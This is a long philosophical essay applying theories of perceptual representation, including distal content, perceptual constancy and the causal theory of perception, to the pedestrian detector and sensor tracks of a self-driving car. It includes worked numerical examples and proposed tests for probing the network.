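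The asymmetry may pick out something further up the causal chain than the worm. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argued that Neander's theory still fails to account for distal content, and Garson reports his counterexample. In it, an insect turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The toad responds to potassium by responding to red, so by Neander's rule its visual state should represent potassium-rich food. But Neander holds that perceptual states represent the visible surfaces of things and not what is hidden inside them.

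Her account of ordinary frogs doesn't help her here. Her reason for denying that a frog's visual state represents food is that the frog's visual system isn't causally sensitive to nutritional value. But in the potassium case, the hidden property does help cause the response, by turning the insect red. She can't fall back on the counterfactual test either, because the same test that picks red over potassium also picks light over worms.

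A car that detects brake lights is a similar case. The driver ahead presses the pedal, the lamps come on and a detector fires. The engineers wanted a response to the lamps because lit lamps usually mean that the car ahead is slowing, so by the means-end rule the detector's state represents slowing. That conclusion is awkward for Neander's view of toads but seems harmless for a car. If a lamp were jammed on, most engineers would probably count the detection as a false alarm.

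Collier replaces Neander's causal notion with covariation and accepts more than one content even for the toad. The toad's cells have the function of varying with both worm-like shapes and prey, and Collier thinks each content explains something. "Worm-like" explains how the visual circuit works, including why it fires at a red earthworm that toads find distasteful. "Prey" explains why snapping is appropriate. The same two kinds of explanation are available for the brake-light detector, with lamps in place of worm-like shapes and slowing in place of prey. But the detector also varies with the light on the chip, and more closely than with lamps or slowing, so a covariation theory still needs a separate reason to exclude that light as a content.

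### Many routes to one state

Fred Dretske offered a different solution in 1986. He conceded that an organism with only one way of detecting something has no clear distal content. For example, some bacteria have an internal magnet that aligns them with geomagnetic north, and he saw no principled way to say that the magnet's state is about north rather than something closer to the bacterium.

In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to put the rat into the same internal state. The state can't be about the image on the retina, because the sound produces it just as well. For the same reason it can't be about the sound, but both routes have the snake in common.

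Dretske answers the objection that the state is about the image *or* the sound by pointing out that some animals learn new cues. The rat may learn to recognise the snake's smell, and later some other sign. Learning can keep adding cues, so no finite list of them gives the state a content that stays the same over time, whereas the snake does. Dretske allowed that at any one moment the state might also have the current list as its content. Garson thinks he shouldn't have allowed this, since content is supposed to follow function. The mechanism common to the species has the function of responding to whatever cues learning recruits, not to a particular list of them.

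Production cars only partly fit this account. The detector has many routes in a loose sense, since a face, a pair of walking legs or the back of a coat may each be enough to make it fire, and agreement between different sensors could add others. But if the company freezes the weights before it sells the car, the detector can't learn new cues on the road. One could treat the company's regular retraining as the learning process, with the fleet in place of the species, but it would be odd if a car's detections stopped being about pedestrians when its owner cancelled the updates.

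### Steady responses to a changing image

If you walk around a square table, the image on your retina keeps changing shape, yet you see one table with one unchanging shape, an effect called shape constancy. In *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, Adams and Maher define a constancy mechanism as a capacity to give a single type of response to varying proximal input, so that the response tracks a single type of distal thing. The mechanism has to favour some causes over others, because a square table and a table that is changing shape could produce the same sequence of images. The philosopher Tyler Burge calls the regularities by which it does so "formation principles", and they work because tables that change shape are rare.

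Schulte uses perceptual constancy to address the distality problem. Balthazar quotes his example of a toad looking at an elongated object 1 centimetre high. The object's image spans 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when the object is far away and 32 degrees when it is close, but the same cells fire in both cases. Whenever the cells fire as they should, the object is present, but no single type of retinal pattern is present every time. Schulte concludes that the toad's state represents the object.

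The same reasoning applies to the camera. If each pixel on the chip is 6 micrometres wide, the 6-millimetre lens has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The 1.7-metre woman's image is then 170 pixels tall when she is 10 metres away, 85 at 20 metres and 42.5 at 40 metres. The system labels her "pedestrian" at all three distances, so the label isn't about an 85-pixel pattern.

The box in the same detection, by contrast, shrinks from 170 pixels to 42.5 as she gets farther away, just as her image does. By Schulte's reasoning, there is no reason to place the box's content beyond the chip, which seems right, since the box marks out part of the image. The track gives her position in metres, which doesn't change when the car moves or the sun goes behind a cloud. Different parts of what the car computes can therefore have contents at different points along the causal chain. Balthazar makes a similar division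 within human experience, where one part may represent the colour of a surface and another the light falling on it.

For size constancy, the car would need a state that stays at 1.7 metres for the woman at every distance and at 0.85 metres for a child-sized dummy. Keeping one label for the woman at every distance isn't enough, because the label could ignore size and apply to the dummy too.

Someone could still say that the label represents a disjunction: a pattern 42.5 pixels high, or 85, or 170, and so on through every height. Roche and Sober describe the same difficulty in terms of probability. Given that a state occurs, a distal object may be more probable than any single retinal pattern, but not more probable than the disjunction of all the patterns. Schulte responds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. He also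 adds an immediacy condition, under which the state represents the cause closest to the perceiver if several equally natural causes remain. The toad's state therefore represents a red speck and not a potassium-rich snack.

Garson objects to each part of this. He argues that Schulte's argument for constancy is really Dretske's argument for having many routes, and that constancy is just one way of having them, normally within a single sense, so Schulte needs to justify the narrower condition. Garson considers the reply that Schulte only meant to explain sensory perception, but he prefers the more general theory. He finds the naturalness condition plausible but ad hoc, whereas Dretske merely observes that some animals can learn new cues. He thinks immediacy answers a different question, because the toad's state is about the insect whether it means "red speck" or "potassium-rich snack", and the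 dispute is over which property the state attributes to the insect.

Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that these criticisms fail and that the Dretskean alternative isn't viable. He names an "empirical problem" and a "problem of changing response functions". Similar difficulties might arise in a car. Open-ended learning doesn't help if the car's detectors are frozen, because they can't learn new cues. If the detectors are regularly retrained, the retraining may change what they are supposed to respond to, and so change their content.

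The charge that naturalness is ad hoc also looks weaker when we compare what the candidate contents explain. Thousands of patterns of different sizes and brightnesses make the detector fire. Saying that pedestrians produce these patterns explains why they belong together, which a list of them doesn't do. That gives us a reason to prefer the shorter content even if we have no theory to rescue.

Garson is right about immediacy in the insect case, but perhaps not in every case. Suppose that in all the training footage people crossed the road only on a green signal. A green signal was then a cause of every correct detection, just as a pedestrian was, and it is no more disjunctive than a pedestrian. The signal and the pedestrian are also separate objects, so the choice isn't between two properties of one object. The immediacy condition correctly picks the pedestrian. Neander could reach the same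 answer, since the detector's error score would have fallen just as far if people had crossed without any signal.

Burge makes the stronger claim that constancy is both necessary and sufficient for perceptual representation. Adams and Maher deny that it is sufficient, arguing that constancy mechanisms are too similar to simple sensory responses for only the former to count as representing. A camera's automatic colour correction supports their view. It can keep a white shirt white at noon and at dusk, but few people would say that the correction circuit perceives the shirt. For the car, it is safer to use selection by training to decide whether a state has content, and to use constancy only to decide how far up the causal chain the content lies.

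### What stays constant in the light

One simple way to correct a camera's colours is to assume that the brightest part of the picture is white. Balthazar bases an objection to Schulte on the same assumption. In the example, a viewer sees only a white surface, which reflects all the light that falls on it, and a grey surface, which reflects half. With 6 units of light on the scene, the white surface reflects 6 and the grey 3. When the light drops to 3 units, the white surface reflects 3 and the grey 1.5, so the white surface now sends as much light to the eye as the grey one did before.

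A visual system can cope with this if it treats the lighting as even and the brightest region as white. The white surface then looks white at both times. But being the brightest region is a property of the incoming light, and it is also present at both times. A single proximal cause therefore accompanies every accurate response, whereas Schulte's argument requires that none does.

The proximal cause is present even when the response is wrong. Suppose 3 units of light fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey. The eye receives 3 units from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey, so the grey surface, now the brightest, looks white. Balthazar thinks many models of colour constancy work in this general way, but with more complicated features of the light in place of "brightest". If so, there is as much reason to say that the visual system's function is to respond to the light as to say that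 its function is to respond to the surface.

A height estimate in the car can work the same way. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road. The farther away someone stands, the shorter her image on the chip, and the distance on the chip from her feet to the horizon shrinks in the same proportion. A network could therefore estimate her height by dividing the first length by the second and multiplying by 1.5 metres.

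| In front of the camera | Height in image (pixels) | Feet below horizon (pixels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 1.7 m, at 10 m | 170 | 150 | 1.13 |
| Woman, 1.7 m, at 20 m | 85 | 75 | 1.13 |
| Woman, 1.7 m, at 40 m | 42.5 | 37.5 | 1.13 |
| Dummy, 0.85 m, at 10 m | 85 | 150 | 0.57 |
| Same dummy on a 75 cm wall, at 10 m | 85 | 75 | 1.13 |

Multiplying the ratio by the camera's height gives 1.7 metres for the woman at every distance and 0.85 metres for the dummy on the road, so the height estimate shows size constancy. But the ratio is still a feature of the image. When the dummy stands on the wall, the ratio is 1.13 and the network outputs "adult" and a distance of 20 metres.

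One could object that a person's height or a surface's colour is a more natural property than a relation between regions of an image. Balthazar answers that a relation isn't a disjunction, and that some philosophers treat certain relations, such as distance, as perfectly natural. He adds that colours are relational too, given how surfaces produce them. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present level and a vacant one. In his simplified example, the gaps are 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts, so the object absorbs light of about those energies and reflects the rest. One could instead identify the colour with the surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, but many different physical structures produce the same disposition, so the colour again looks disjunctive.

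The chemistry matters less for pedestrians than for colours, but the point about relations still applies. A height of 1.7 metres may be somewhat simpler than a ratio of two lengths on a chip, but the ratio is not a disjunction, so naturalness in Schulte's sense gives us no reason to prefer the height.

A better reply is that good vision systems don't rely on one feature. If the car drives 5 metres forward, the woman, now 15 metres away, grows from 85 pixels to 113, while the dummy on the wall, now 5 metres away, grows from 85 to 170. A network that compares successive frames can tell them apart even though both had the same ratio in the first image. It can also estimate the woman's height when a parked car hides her feet. If some correct estimates depend on the horizon and others on motion, they don't all depend on one simple feature of the images, and the proximal candidate becomes a list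 again.

Balthazar could answer that the network must compute something from its input, however complicated, and that every input leading to an estimate of 1.7 metres shares the property of producing that estimate. This is true of any system. But a state that represented this property could never be wrong as long as the network ran properly, because having the property amounts to being an input that produces the state. Like the crude causal theory, this answer cannot allow for error.

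One can also still appeal to Neander's asymmetry. The ratio was useful in training because it was a way of finding people's heights, and nobody needed people's heights as a way of finding the ratio. Balthazar's argument targets Schulte's conditions and doesn't show that this asymmetry is mistaken. His objection therefore seems to show that constancy isn't enough by itself, especially where a system achieves it with a single trick, but it is much less damaging to a theory that combines constancy with the means-end condition.

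### When training never varied the scene

Balthazar regards another of his objections as minor, but it matters more for machines than for animals. Suppose a species has a constancy mechanism but lives where conditions never change, so that a given distal property always produces the same proximal pattern. Selection favours the visual system in those conditions. Its descendants could cope with other lighting, but no ancestor ever had to. Both the pattern and the distal property were therefore present in every case that gave the system its function, so Schulte's argument can't separate them. Balthazar suggests that Schulte might modify the theory or accept the result.

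This is far-fetched for an animal, but a company could easily do it to a detector. Suppose a company trains a pedestrian detector only on footage from a camera fixed to a factory wall, and everyone in the footage walks along a line 20 metres away at noon. An adult 1.7 metres tall is always 85 pixels high. The company then puts the detector in a car, where it happens to work at 40 metres and at dusk.

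The rules give different results for this detector. Under the means-end rule, its state represented pedestrians from the start, since the company used the patterns to find pedestrians. Schulte's original conditions leave the content undecided between a pedestrian and a pattern about 85 pixels high, and the detector's later success in the car came too late to change its history. Dretske's rule also provides little basis for deciding, at least if every person in the footage looked much the same. The undecided result is defensible because, as long as the detector stayed at the factory, no success or failure there would have depended on which of the two it represented. Further training on footage from the road would supply the missing variation.

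Training may also vary some conditions and not others. If the factory had filmed at all hours but still at one distance, brightness would have varied while height in the image stayed almost the same. This variation would rule out a pattern of one particular brightness as the content, but not a pattern about 85 pixels high. Varying the distance as well would rule out the fixed height. But if every image came from one model of camera, "a human outline as this camera renders it" would still be a possible content, and the detector might fail when the supplier changed the lens. To support a distal reading, engineers need to know which conditions varied in the training data, which they can't learn from the number of images.

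Developers often add variation artificially by taking one photograph of a pedestrian and making copies that are smaller, darker or tinted, all with the same label. This trains the network to give one response to many patterns, which seems to meet Schulte's requirement, but the resized copies lack information about distance. When software halves the size of the whole photograph, the woman and the road shrink together, much as they would with a lens of shorter focal length. The copy doesn't show how the image would change if she walked farther along the same road. A network might learn from such copies to ignore size without learning to estimate it, and it would then label her more reliably than it could locate her.

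### Measuring constancy in a network

A constancy score is evidence about what a state represents, but it doesn't make the state represent a pedestrian. Roche and Sober's *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs* draws this distinction between what gives a state its content and how we find out what that content is. The usual accuracy score for a detector is poor evidence of this kind because it averages over near and far people in good and bad light, so a network can score well while handling one distance badly.

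A direct test would vary the proximal signal while holding the distal property fixed. To test size constancy, engineers could film dummies of several heights at 20 metres and fit a probe to predict their heights from the network's activations. They would then move the dummies to 40 metres and use the same probe. Refitting it would spoil the test, because the probe itself might learn to correct for distance.

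At 40 metres a 1.7-metre dummy is 42.5 pixels tall, the same as a 0.85-metre dummy at 20 metres. If the activations only follow the size of the image, the probe will read about 0.85 metres. If constancy is perfect, it will read 1.7. Psychologists score human constancy with a ratio that also works here:

constancy = (reading − reading expected from the image alone) ÷ (true value − reading expected from the image alone)

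A reading of 1.5 metres, for instance, gives (1.5 − 0.85)/(1.7 − 0.85), or about 0.76. The same formula works for surface brightness. A grey coat that reflects half the light sends back 3 units under a light of 6, and 1.5 under a light of 3. If the probe was fitted in the brighter light and the network has no constancy, the probe will read 0.25 in the dimmer light, as though the coat reflected only a quarter of the light. A reading of 0.4 gives (0.4 − 0.25)/(0.5 − 0.25), or 0.6.

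Even a score of 1 wouldn't answer Balthazar's objection, because a network could reach it using only the horizon. The engineers should therefore remove the cues one at a time. They can hide the horizon, cover the dummy's feet, freeze the video to remove motion, and put a small dummy on a wall. If hiding the horizon lowers the score from 0.76 to nearly zero, the network was relying on a single feature of the image, and only the means-end rule supports a distal reading. If the score stays high after each removal and falls only when the engineers remove all the cues together, no single feature can explain it.

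Roche and Sober also propose a way to weigh hypotheses about content against each other, the Akaike Information Criterion. It rewards a hypothesis for fitting the data and penalises it for every number that someone has to adjust to get the fit. In its usual form the score is twice the number of adjustable numbers minus twice the logarithm of the probability of the data, and lower is better. Three hypotheses about when the detector fires might do as follows on the same invented recordings:

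| The detector fires at | Adjustable numbers | Log probability of the data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, with some errors | 2 | −200 | 404 |
| Any of a long list of patterns | 40 | −180 | 440 |
| One simple feature of the image | 2 | −185 | 374 |

The list of patterns fits the detector's behaviour better than the pedestrian does, but it loses because it needs so many adjustments. A hypothesis on which the detector sometimes makes mistakes can therefore beat one on which it hardly ever does. The single feature beats both. If the engineers have found such a feature, the criterion favours placing the content at the chip, and they should check whether the single-feature hypothesis still wins on recordings without that cue. If the detector keeps finding people on a road where the horizon is out of sight, that will count heavily against the single-feature hypothesis.

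## Deciding which individual object is perceived

Even if a detection represents a pedestrian 20 metres ahead rather than the light on the chip, we still don't know which pedestrian it is about. The pedestrian's twin would fit the description just as well, so most philosophers think the answer depends on what caused the perceptual state, though some consider how well an object fits the state's content.

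### Matching without seeing

H. P. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, argued that an object can match your experience exactly even if you don't see it. In one case, it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one, right in front of them. But an expert is producing the experience by stimulating the person's brain, and it would continue unchanged if somebody took the clock away. Grice thinks we would deny that the person sees the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing the experience. In another case, a mirror hides a pillar and reflects a similar one that stands elsewhere. The person sees the reflected pillar, even though the hidden one is where the pillar appears to be.

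The car could be right by the same kind of accident. Suppose a software fault makes the detector output a stored test result, "pedestrian, 20 metres, straight ahead", on every frame. If a pedestrian happens to be standing there, the output is correct, but she did not cause it.

So it seems that a person sees an object only if the object helps to cause their experience. But that isn't enough, because the sun and the person's eyes help to cause the experience too. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that a change in the sun or the eyes would affect everything the person sees, whereas a change in the clock would affect only part of it. Grice replied with an example of several objects on a dark night, each lit by its own concealed torch. If one torch fails, only one object disappears from view, yet the person doesn't see the torch. Similarly, if a street lamp that lights only the pedestrian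 failed, only the pedestrian would disappear from the car's image.

Grice's own solution was that the object must cause the experience in the right kind of way, which he explained by examples. One is the way your hand makes it look as if there is a hand before you when you look at it in good light. He left specialists to describe the process, because people can understand the word "see" without knowing anything about light waves. He also set no limit on how inaccurate the experience may be, since you can see something through distorting glass without recognising it.

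### The right object in the wrong way

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, David Lewis (1980) collected cases in which an object causes a matching experience but the person still doesn't see the object. Philosophers call this kind of causal link a deviant causal chain. In one case, a wizard stands in front of someone and casts a spell that makes them hallucinate at random, and by chance they hallucinate a scene just like the one before them, including the wizard. In another, a blind person has electrodes in the brain that can produce an experience of one particular landscape. A light meter on the person's head switches the electrodes on whenever the scene is bright enough. One day the person faces a landscape that matches the experience and is bright enough to trigger it.

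We could reproduce the second case in a car by wiring a light meter to the stored output "pedestrian, 20 metres, straight ahead". Suppose a pedestrian in a white coat makes the scene just bright enough to trigger it. She has caused a correct output, but a white van would have triggered the same output.

Lewis objects to the obvious remedy of requiring the normal process, in which light from the object forms an image on the retina and signals travel up the optic nerve, because it rules out too much. If doctors found that a few people's visual systems worked on different principles, we wouldn't conclude that those people had never seen anything. He also says that blind people will see once engineers perfect a prosthetic eye made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain. Lewis rejects stretching "the normal process" to include these cases, because we decide which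 processes to include by already knowing which ones would let someone see. His objection matters for cars because they have no retinas, and a LiDAR measures distance with its own laser.

Lewis also denies that the process has to work often. A prosthetic eye with a loose wire might produce meaningless splotches nearly all the time, but its owner sees whenever the wire makes contact. Likewise, a car whose camera cable works for one frame in a hundred detects a pedestrian in that frame.

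What matters, on Lewis's account, is what would have happened if the scene had been different. A person sees if the scene causes a matching experience as part of a suitable pattern of counterfactual dependence. There must be a large class of alternative scenes that divides into many groups, and two things must be true:

- any scene in the class would have caused an experience that closely matched it;
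- scenes from different groups would have caused different experiences.

The prosthetic eye meets the condition, but the light meter fails because the only experience it produces is of one landscape, whatever is out there. The condition comes in degrees, since the class can be larger or smaller, the groups more or less numerous and the match more or less close, and Lewis accepts that there will be borderline cases. He also allows exceptions. You can see now even though a powerful laser would blind you before you saw it.

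To see a scene, a person must have an experience that depends on it. Lewis imagines a fast computer that predicts someone's random hallucinations a few seconds ahead and lights up a screen to match them. The match is perfect, but the person doesn't see the screen, because an earlier brain state causes both the hallucination and the picture. If someone changed the picture by hand, the hallucination would stay the same. For the same reason, perfect agreement between a car's outputs and a test track wouldn't show that the car was detecting anything on the track.

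Lewis was analysing whether someone sees at all, and he set aside which particular thing they see. But we can adapt his condition to individual objects by changing one object at a time and asking whether the state would have changed to match.

### The censor

In Lewis's hardest case, a person's eyes work normally and the scene causes a matching experience through them, but a censor stands ready to produce exactly that experience if the scene is any different. The scene happens to be the right one, so the censor does nothing. Lewis concluded that the person doesn't see, because they can't tell one scene from another and the match is luck.

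Bruce Le Catt (1982) soon replied in the same journal. His paper, *Censored Vision*, said this was clearly a case of seeing and claimed that most of the people he had asked agreed. According to *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, a paper about theories of vision as prediction, Le Catt was Lewis, writing under his cat's name.

Le Catt's correction is to look at the process one step at a time. A cautious company might add a separate program for streets near schools. The program checks each image and, unless the image shows a pedestrian straight ahead at 20 metres, makes the car output that there is one anyway. When a pedestrian really is there, the program does not intervene, and the output comes from the ordinary detector.

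- If she had stood a metre to the left, the final output would have been the same, because the rule would have stepped in.
- If she had stood a metre to the left, the detector's own result would still have moved to the left.
- If the detector's result had been further left while the image and the idle rule stayed as they are, the final output would have been further left too.

The output therefore depends on the detector's result, which depends on the pedestrian, although the output doesn't depend on the pedestrian. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and counts it as enough for seeing. It also suggests testing whether the output changes accordingly when the detector's result is altered after the rule has checked the image.

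Le Catt assumes that the censor is separate from the mechanism that produces the experience. If the two are integrated, he finds no clear answer. An example would be a network that had learned in training to always report pedestrians near schools, since the engineers would find no separate rule to keep inactive.

Le Catt has the better answer to which individual the output is about, because the pedestrian was part of the causal chain that produced the output's present value. But Lewis was right that something is missing. Near a school, this car would report a pedestrian straight ahead whether or not one was there, so nobody should rely on the report.

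### Making a difference and producing an effect

The dispute about the censor depends partly on what we mean by "cause". *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* borrows the philosopher Ned Hall's idea that we have two concepts of causation. On one, a cause makes a difference, meaning that the effect wouldn't have happened without it. On the other, a cause produces its effect through a physical process, for example by transferring energy. Suppose Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits it first. Her throw produces the shattering but makes no difference to whether the bottle shatters, because Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

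The paper argues that seeing requires production, using two variations on Grice's clock example. In both, someone wears a device that can give them an experience of a clock by stimulating their brain, and a sensor in a shelf detects whether a clock is there.

- In *Censor*, the sensor delays the device if there is a clock, so the person's experience comes from light in the usual way. Without the clock, the device would have produced the same experience. The person seems to see the clock, although it makes no difference to what they experience.
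- In *Detector*, the sensor would switch the device off if there were no clock. There is one, so the sensor does nothing and the device produces the experience. The clock makes a difference, but it transfers no energy to the experience, and the person doesn't seem to see it.

*Detector* is weaker evidence against difference-making than it seems. The experience depends only on whether a clock is there, so moving the clock along the shelf or swapping it for a larger one wouldn't change the experience. Lewis holds that seeing requires many different scenes to produce different, matching experiences, so his account also implies that the person doesn't see the clock.

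A case with finer dependence is harder to judge. Predictive processing is the theory that higher stages of the visual system predict what lower stages will receive, and lower stages send a signal up only when the prediction is wrong. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* concludes that, if this theory is right, much of what we call seeing is accurate hallucination. When a prediction is correct, no signal reaches the higher stage, so nothing physically connects it to the object.

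A car might reduce the data it transmits in the same way. Its tracker predicts where the pedestrian will appear in the next frame, and the camera unit sends a correction only if she is more than 2 pixels from that point. On the production account, the car perceives her in frames that need a correction and hallucinates her correctly in the others. But the track is equally accurate in both kinds of frame, and the camera unit would have sent a correction if she had stepped aside.

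This result seems wrong, and the problem isn't limited to data-saving cameras. Lewis mentions electronic gates whose output depends partly on a second signal not arriving. Light makes the rods and cones in the human retina release less of their chemical messenger, and some of the next cells respond to that drop. If absences break the causal connection, ordinary eyes may not see either. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* accepts that absences can be causes elsewhere, as when a bullet to the heart kills by keeping oxygen from the brain, but holds that perception is different because it puts the mind in contact with the world. That may matter for human experience, but it gives an engineer no reason to treat the two kinds of frame differently. Stepwise dependence gives a plausible result for both the school rule and the data-saving camera, so it is a better guide for the car.

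Difference-making has its own trouble with absences. Sartre described seeing that his friend Pierre was absent from a café. His experience would have been different if Pierre had been there, but also if Stalin had been, and it is odd to say that he saw Stalin's absence. A similar problem arises when the car reports that the road is clear. The report is about a stretch of road, which it represents as empty. It depends on the absence of everyone who might have been standing there, but we needn't count all of them as things it is about.

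### What people say about seeing

Grice and the philosopher P. F. Strawson held that the causal condition is part of our ordinary concept of seeing. In *Folk Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception*, Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2016) tested whether people without philosophical training use the word "see" that way. Of the 140 people who completed the survey, they excluded 7 who had studied philosophy and 65 who got at least one comprehension question wrong. The remaining 68, nearly all of them students, read six short cases and rated how strongly they agreed that they would see the actual object, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 10 (agree strongly).

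| Case | What happens | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | a mirror hides the pillar and reflects another | 2.1 |
| Dog | a headset hides the dog and shows another | 2.4 |
| Elephant | a drug makes a tomato look like an elephant | 2.6 |
| Clock | a scientist stimulates the brain | 4.4 |
| Snake | a drug happens to produce a matching experience | 4.7 |
| Tomato | normal vision | 9.4 |

The participants clearly denied that someone saw an object when something blocked the view. They were divided about Clock and Snake, where nothing blocked it. The most common rating for both was 1, but 15% gave Clock a 10 and 21% gave Snake a 10. Roberts and colleagues concluded that ordinary judgements strongly support at most a "no blocker" condition, which says that you can't see an object if something physical is in the way. This condition is weaker than a causal one, and it would not rule out seeing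 in the faulty detector case, because the pedestrian was in plain view.

In an online symposium on the study, hosted by The Brains Blog, Aaron Henry suggested that participants may have imagined the clock causing the experience in the normal way, with the scientist as a backup. Clock would then be like the censor case, and people who said they saw the clock could still accept a causal condition. Another commenter worried about the wording and about the exclusion of half the sample. Roberts answered that the survey had 18 comprehension questions and excluded anyone who made a single mistake. He also said that in a small further experiment, which tried to make the lack of a causal link clearer, many people still agreed that they would see the object.

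*Reflective Intuitions about the Causal Theory of Perception across Sensory Modalities* (Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke, 2020), a larger follow-up, dealt with some of these worries. The researchers recruited 800 people online and analysed the answers of 605, including 215 who judged cases about vision. In the new case without a blocker, the person's optic nerve wasn't working, which makes it much harder to imagine a normal causal route running alongside the drug. The researchers report that the results replicated the earlier study and gave reason to doubt that more reflection would lead people to agree with the philosophers.

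Hyman (2003), in *The Evidence of our Senses*, raises a different objection to the causal condition. Strawson had argued that perceiving an object requires a relation to it that prevents us from being right about it by luck, and that only causal dependence could do this. Hyman imagines a spectator who sees a famous sprinter at a race and correctly takes her to be that sprinter, not knowing that she has an identical twin who also races. The spectator is right by luck but still sees her. This is a good objection to Strawson's argument. It also distinguishes perceiving an individual from being able to tell her from others, which are easy to confuse in the car's case. The car's detection can be about the woman in the road even if the car could never tell her from her twin.

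We can still use a causal rule for machines. The survey and Hyman's argument concern whether causation is part of the ordinary idea of seeing, whereas we want to know which person a detection is about. A causal rule can answer that well even if a fifth of students use the word "see" more loosely.

### Whether the best fit is the referent

A different view is that a state is about whatever best fits its content. This works well when the content is accurate and only one object matches it, but fails when the system makes systematic mistakes.

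The camera that a mechanic remounted five degrees off makes everything 20 metres ahead appear about 1.75 metres too far left. The woman is straight ahead at that distance, and her twin is 1.75 metres to the left of her. The woman causes a detection that places a pedestrian exactly where the twin is. The twin causes a detection that places a pedestrian about 3.5 metres to the left of the woman, where there is nobody. If a detection is about whatever object fits it best, the first is about the twin and is perfectly accurate. The second is probably about the twin too, since she is the nearest match. The car would then have two detections of the twin and none of the woman in its path.

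On a causal account, each detection is about the person who caused it, and each places that person 1.75 metres too far left. This describes the fault much better, because a single five-degree correction fixes both detections.

A defender of fit can include the cause in the content. According to *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing*, the philosopher John Searle held that when you seem to see an object, it looks to you as if that object is causing your experience. The content of the first detection would then be "a pedestrian 1.75 metres to the left is causing this state". The woman fits the causal part of this content, and the twin fits the position. The theory gives the right answer only if the causal part outweighs the position, and then it hardly differs from a causal theory. It is also doubtful that a box, a label and a confidence score represent anything about their own cause.

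Causation alone isn't enough either. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* largely accepts Grice's account of which object someone sees, but criticizes his theory for implying that you see a perfectly camouflaged moth because it causes part of your view of the bark. A child playing hide-and-seek couldn't say "I see you" just because the hidden player caused part of the child's view. Likewise, a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark hedge affects hundreds of pixels, but if the network never distinguishes her from the hedge, none of its detections is about her.

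Lens flare raises the opposite problem. When it makes the detector fire on an empty road, the sun caused the detection through light entering the lens. We need some reason to deny that the detection is about the sun.

On hybrid accounts, the content of a perceptual state helps determine which of its causes the state is about. On Tyler Burge's hybrid account, a perceptual state has a singular element, which works like the word "that" in "that pedestrian", and attributive elements such as "pedestrian" or "upright". Which individual the state picks out depends on a causal encounter on that occasion, and the attributive elements guide the selection. They can help explain why the detection is about the woman and not the lamp that lights her.

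Any hybrid faces a difficult question about how much of the content must be accurate. If the label had to be right, the detector could never mistake a mannequin for a pedestrian, because a wrong label would mean it had not picked out the mannequin at all. Grice's distorting glass also suggests that we can see things while getting most of their features wrong. So the requirement has to be weak, perhaps only that there is some solid object in or near the road, which would include the mannequin but rule out the sun. A weak hybrid of this kind, in which causation mostly determines which object is perceived, seems the best choice for the car.

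### Moving the pedestrian

Engineers can apply the causal part of this account. In a simple camera, the distance of an object's image from the centre is the focal length multiplied by the object's sideways distance, divided by how far ahead the object is. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian 20 metres ahead steps 1 metre to the right, her image moves 1,000 × 1 ÷ 20 = 50 pixels to the right. The table compares this with other changes, starting from a correctly mounted camera that points straight at her.

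| Change | Position of her image | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| She steps 1 metre to the right | 50 pixels to the right | almost unchanged |
| The sun dims by half | unchanged | darker |
| A lamp lighting only her moves 1 metre | unchanged | unchanged |
| The camera turns 1 degree to the right | about 17 pixels to the left | shifts by a similar amount |
| Her twin, hidden behind a van, steps 1 metre | unchanged | unchanged |

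If the detection's box shifts by 50 pixels when the pedestrian moves, but stays put when the sun, the lamp or the twin moves, the detection is about her and not about them. This test improves on Price's idea by measuring how the state changes as well as whether it changes. Switching off the lamp might remove the detection, but moving the lamp doesn't make the car place a pedestrian somewhere else to match. Turning the camera moves the box, but it also moves everything else in the image.

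The test also roughly measures Lewis's pattern. If the box is accurate to 5 pixels, the detector can distinguish positions 10 centimetres apart, or about 100 positions across a road 10 metres wide. The stored test result has only one position, so it fails the test no matter how often that position is correct.

The test doesn't settle whether the content is about the pedestrian or the pattern of light on the chip, because that pattern also moves 50 pixels. It also doesn't separate the pedestrian from things that move with her, such as her coat. Lewis noted a similar question about whether you see something when only its front surface affects you. The attributed property can help distinguish the woman from her coat, since only she is a pedestrian.

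Devices that copy movement are more troublesome. Suppose a dummy on a motorised rail copies a woman in the hall next door. When she steps a metre to the right, so does the dummy, and the image moves 50 pixels. Yet the car is detecting the dummy. The engineers could show this by locking the rail and asking her to step again, since this time the image would stay still. But the same argument would count against an ordinary pedestrian. If they could hold the light on the chip fixed while she moved, her image would stay still too. So we have to decide how far out the content lies before we use the test, and then compare only candidates at that distance. The woman next door is then like the green signal that brought a pedestrian into the road, a cause too far back. (Video links also copy movement, but may need a different answer.)

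Sometimes the test gives no single answer. Suppose the twins stand so close together that the detector draws one box around both. If the one on the right steps 1 metre to the right and the box stretches to fit both, its right edge moves 50 pixels and its centre moves 25. If her sister steps 1 metre to the left instead, the left edge and centre move left by the same amounts. The detection depends equally on each twin, and the label "pedestrian" fits both. We could say that the detection is about the pair and wrongly represents them as one person, or that it fails to refer to anyone. The braking software should stop for them either way, but the tracker will need a way to handle the twins walking apart.

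## Tracing a fused estimate back to one object

A detection comes from one image, but a track combines camera, LiDAR and radar measurements over several seconds. If all these measurements come from the woman in the road, the car has several routes to the same state. On Dretske's view, that is a reason to say the track is about her and not about the input to any one sensor. But some of the measurements may come from her twin or a wall, and then it is harder to know what the track is about.

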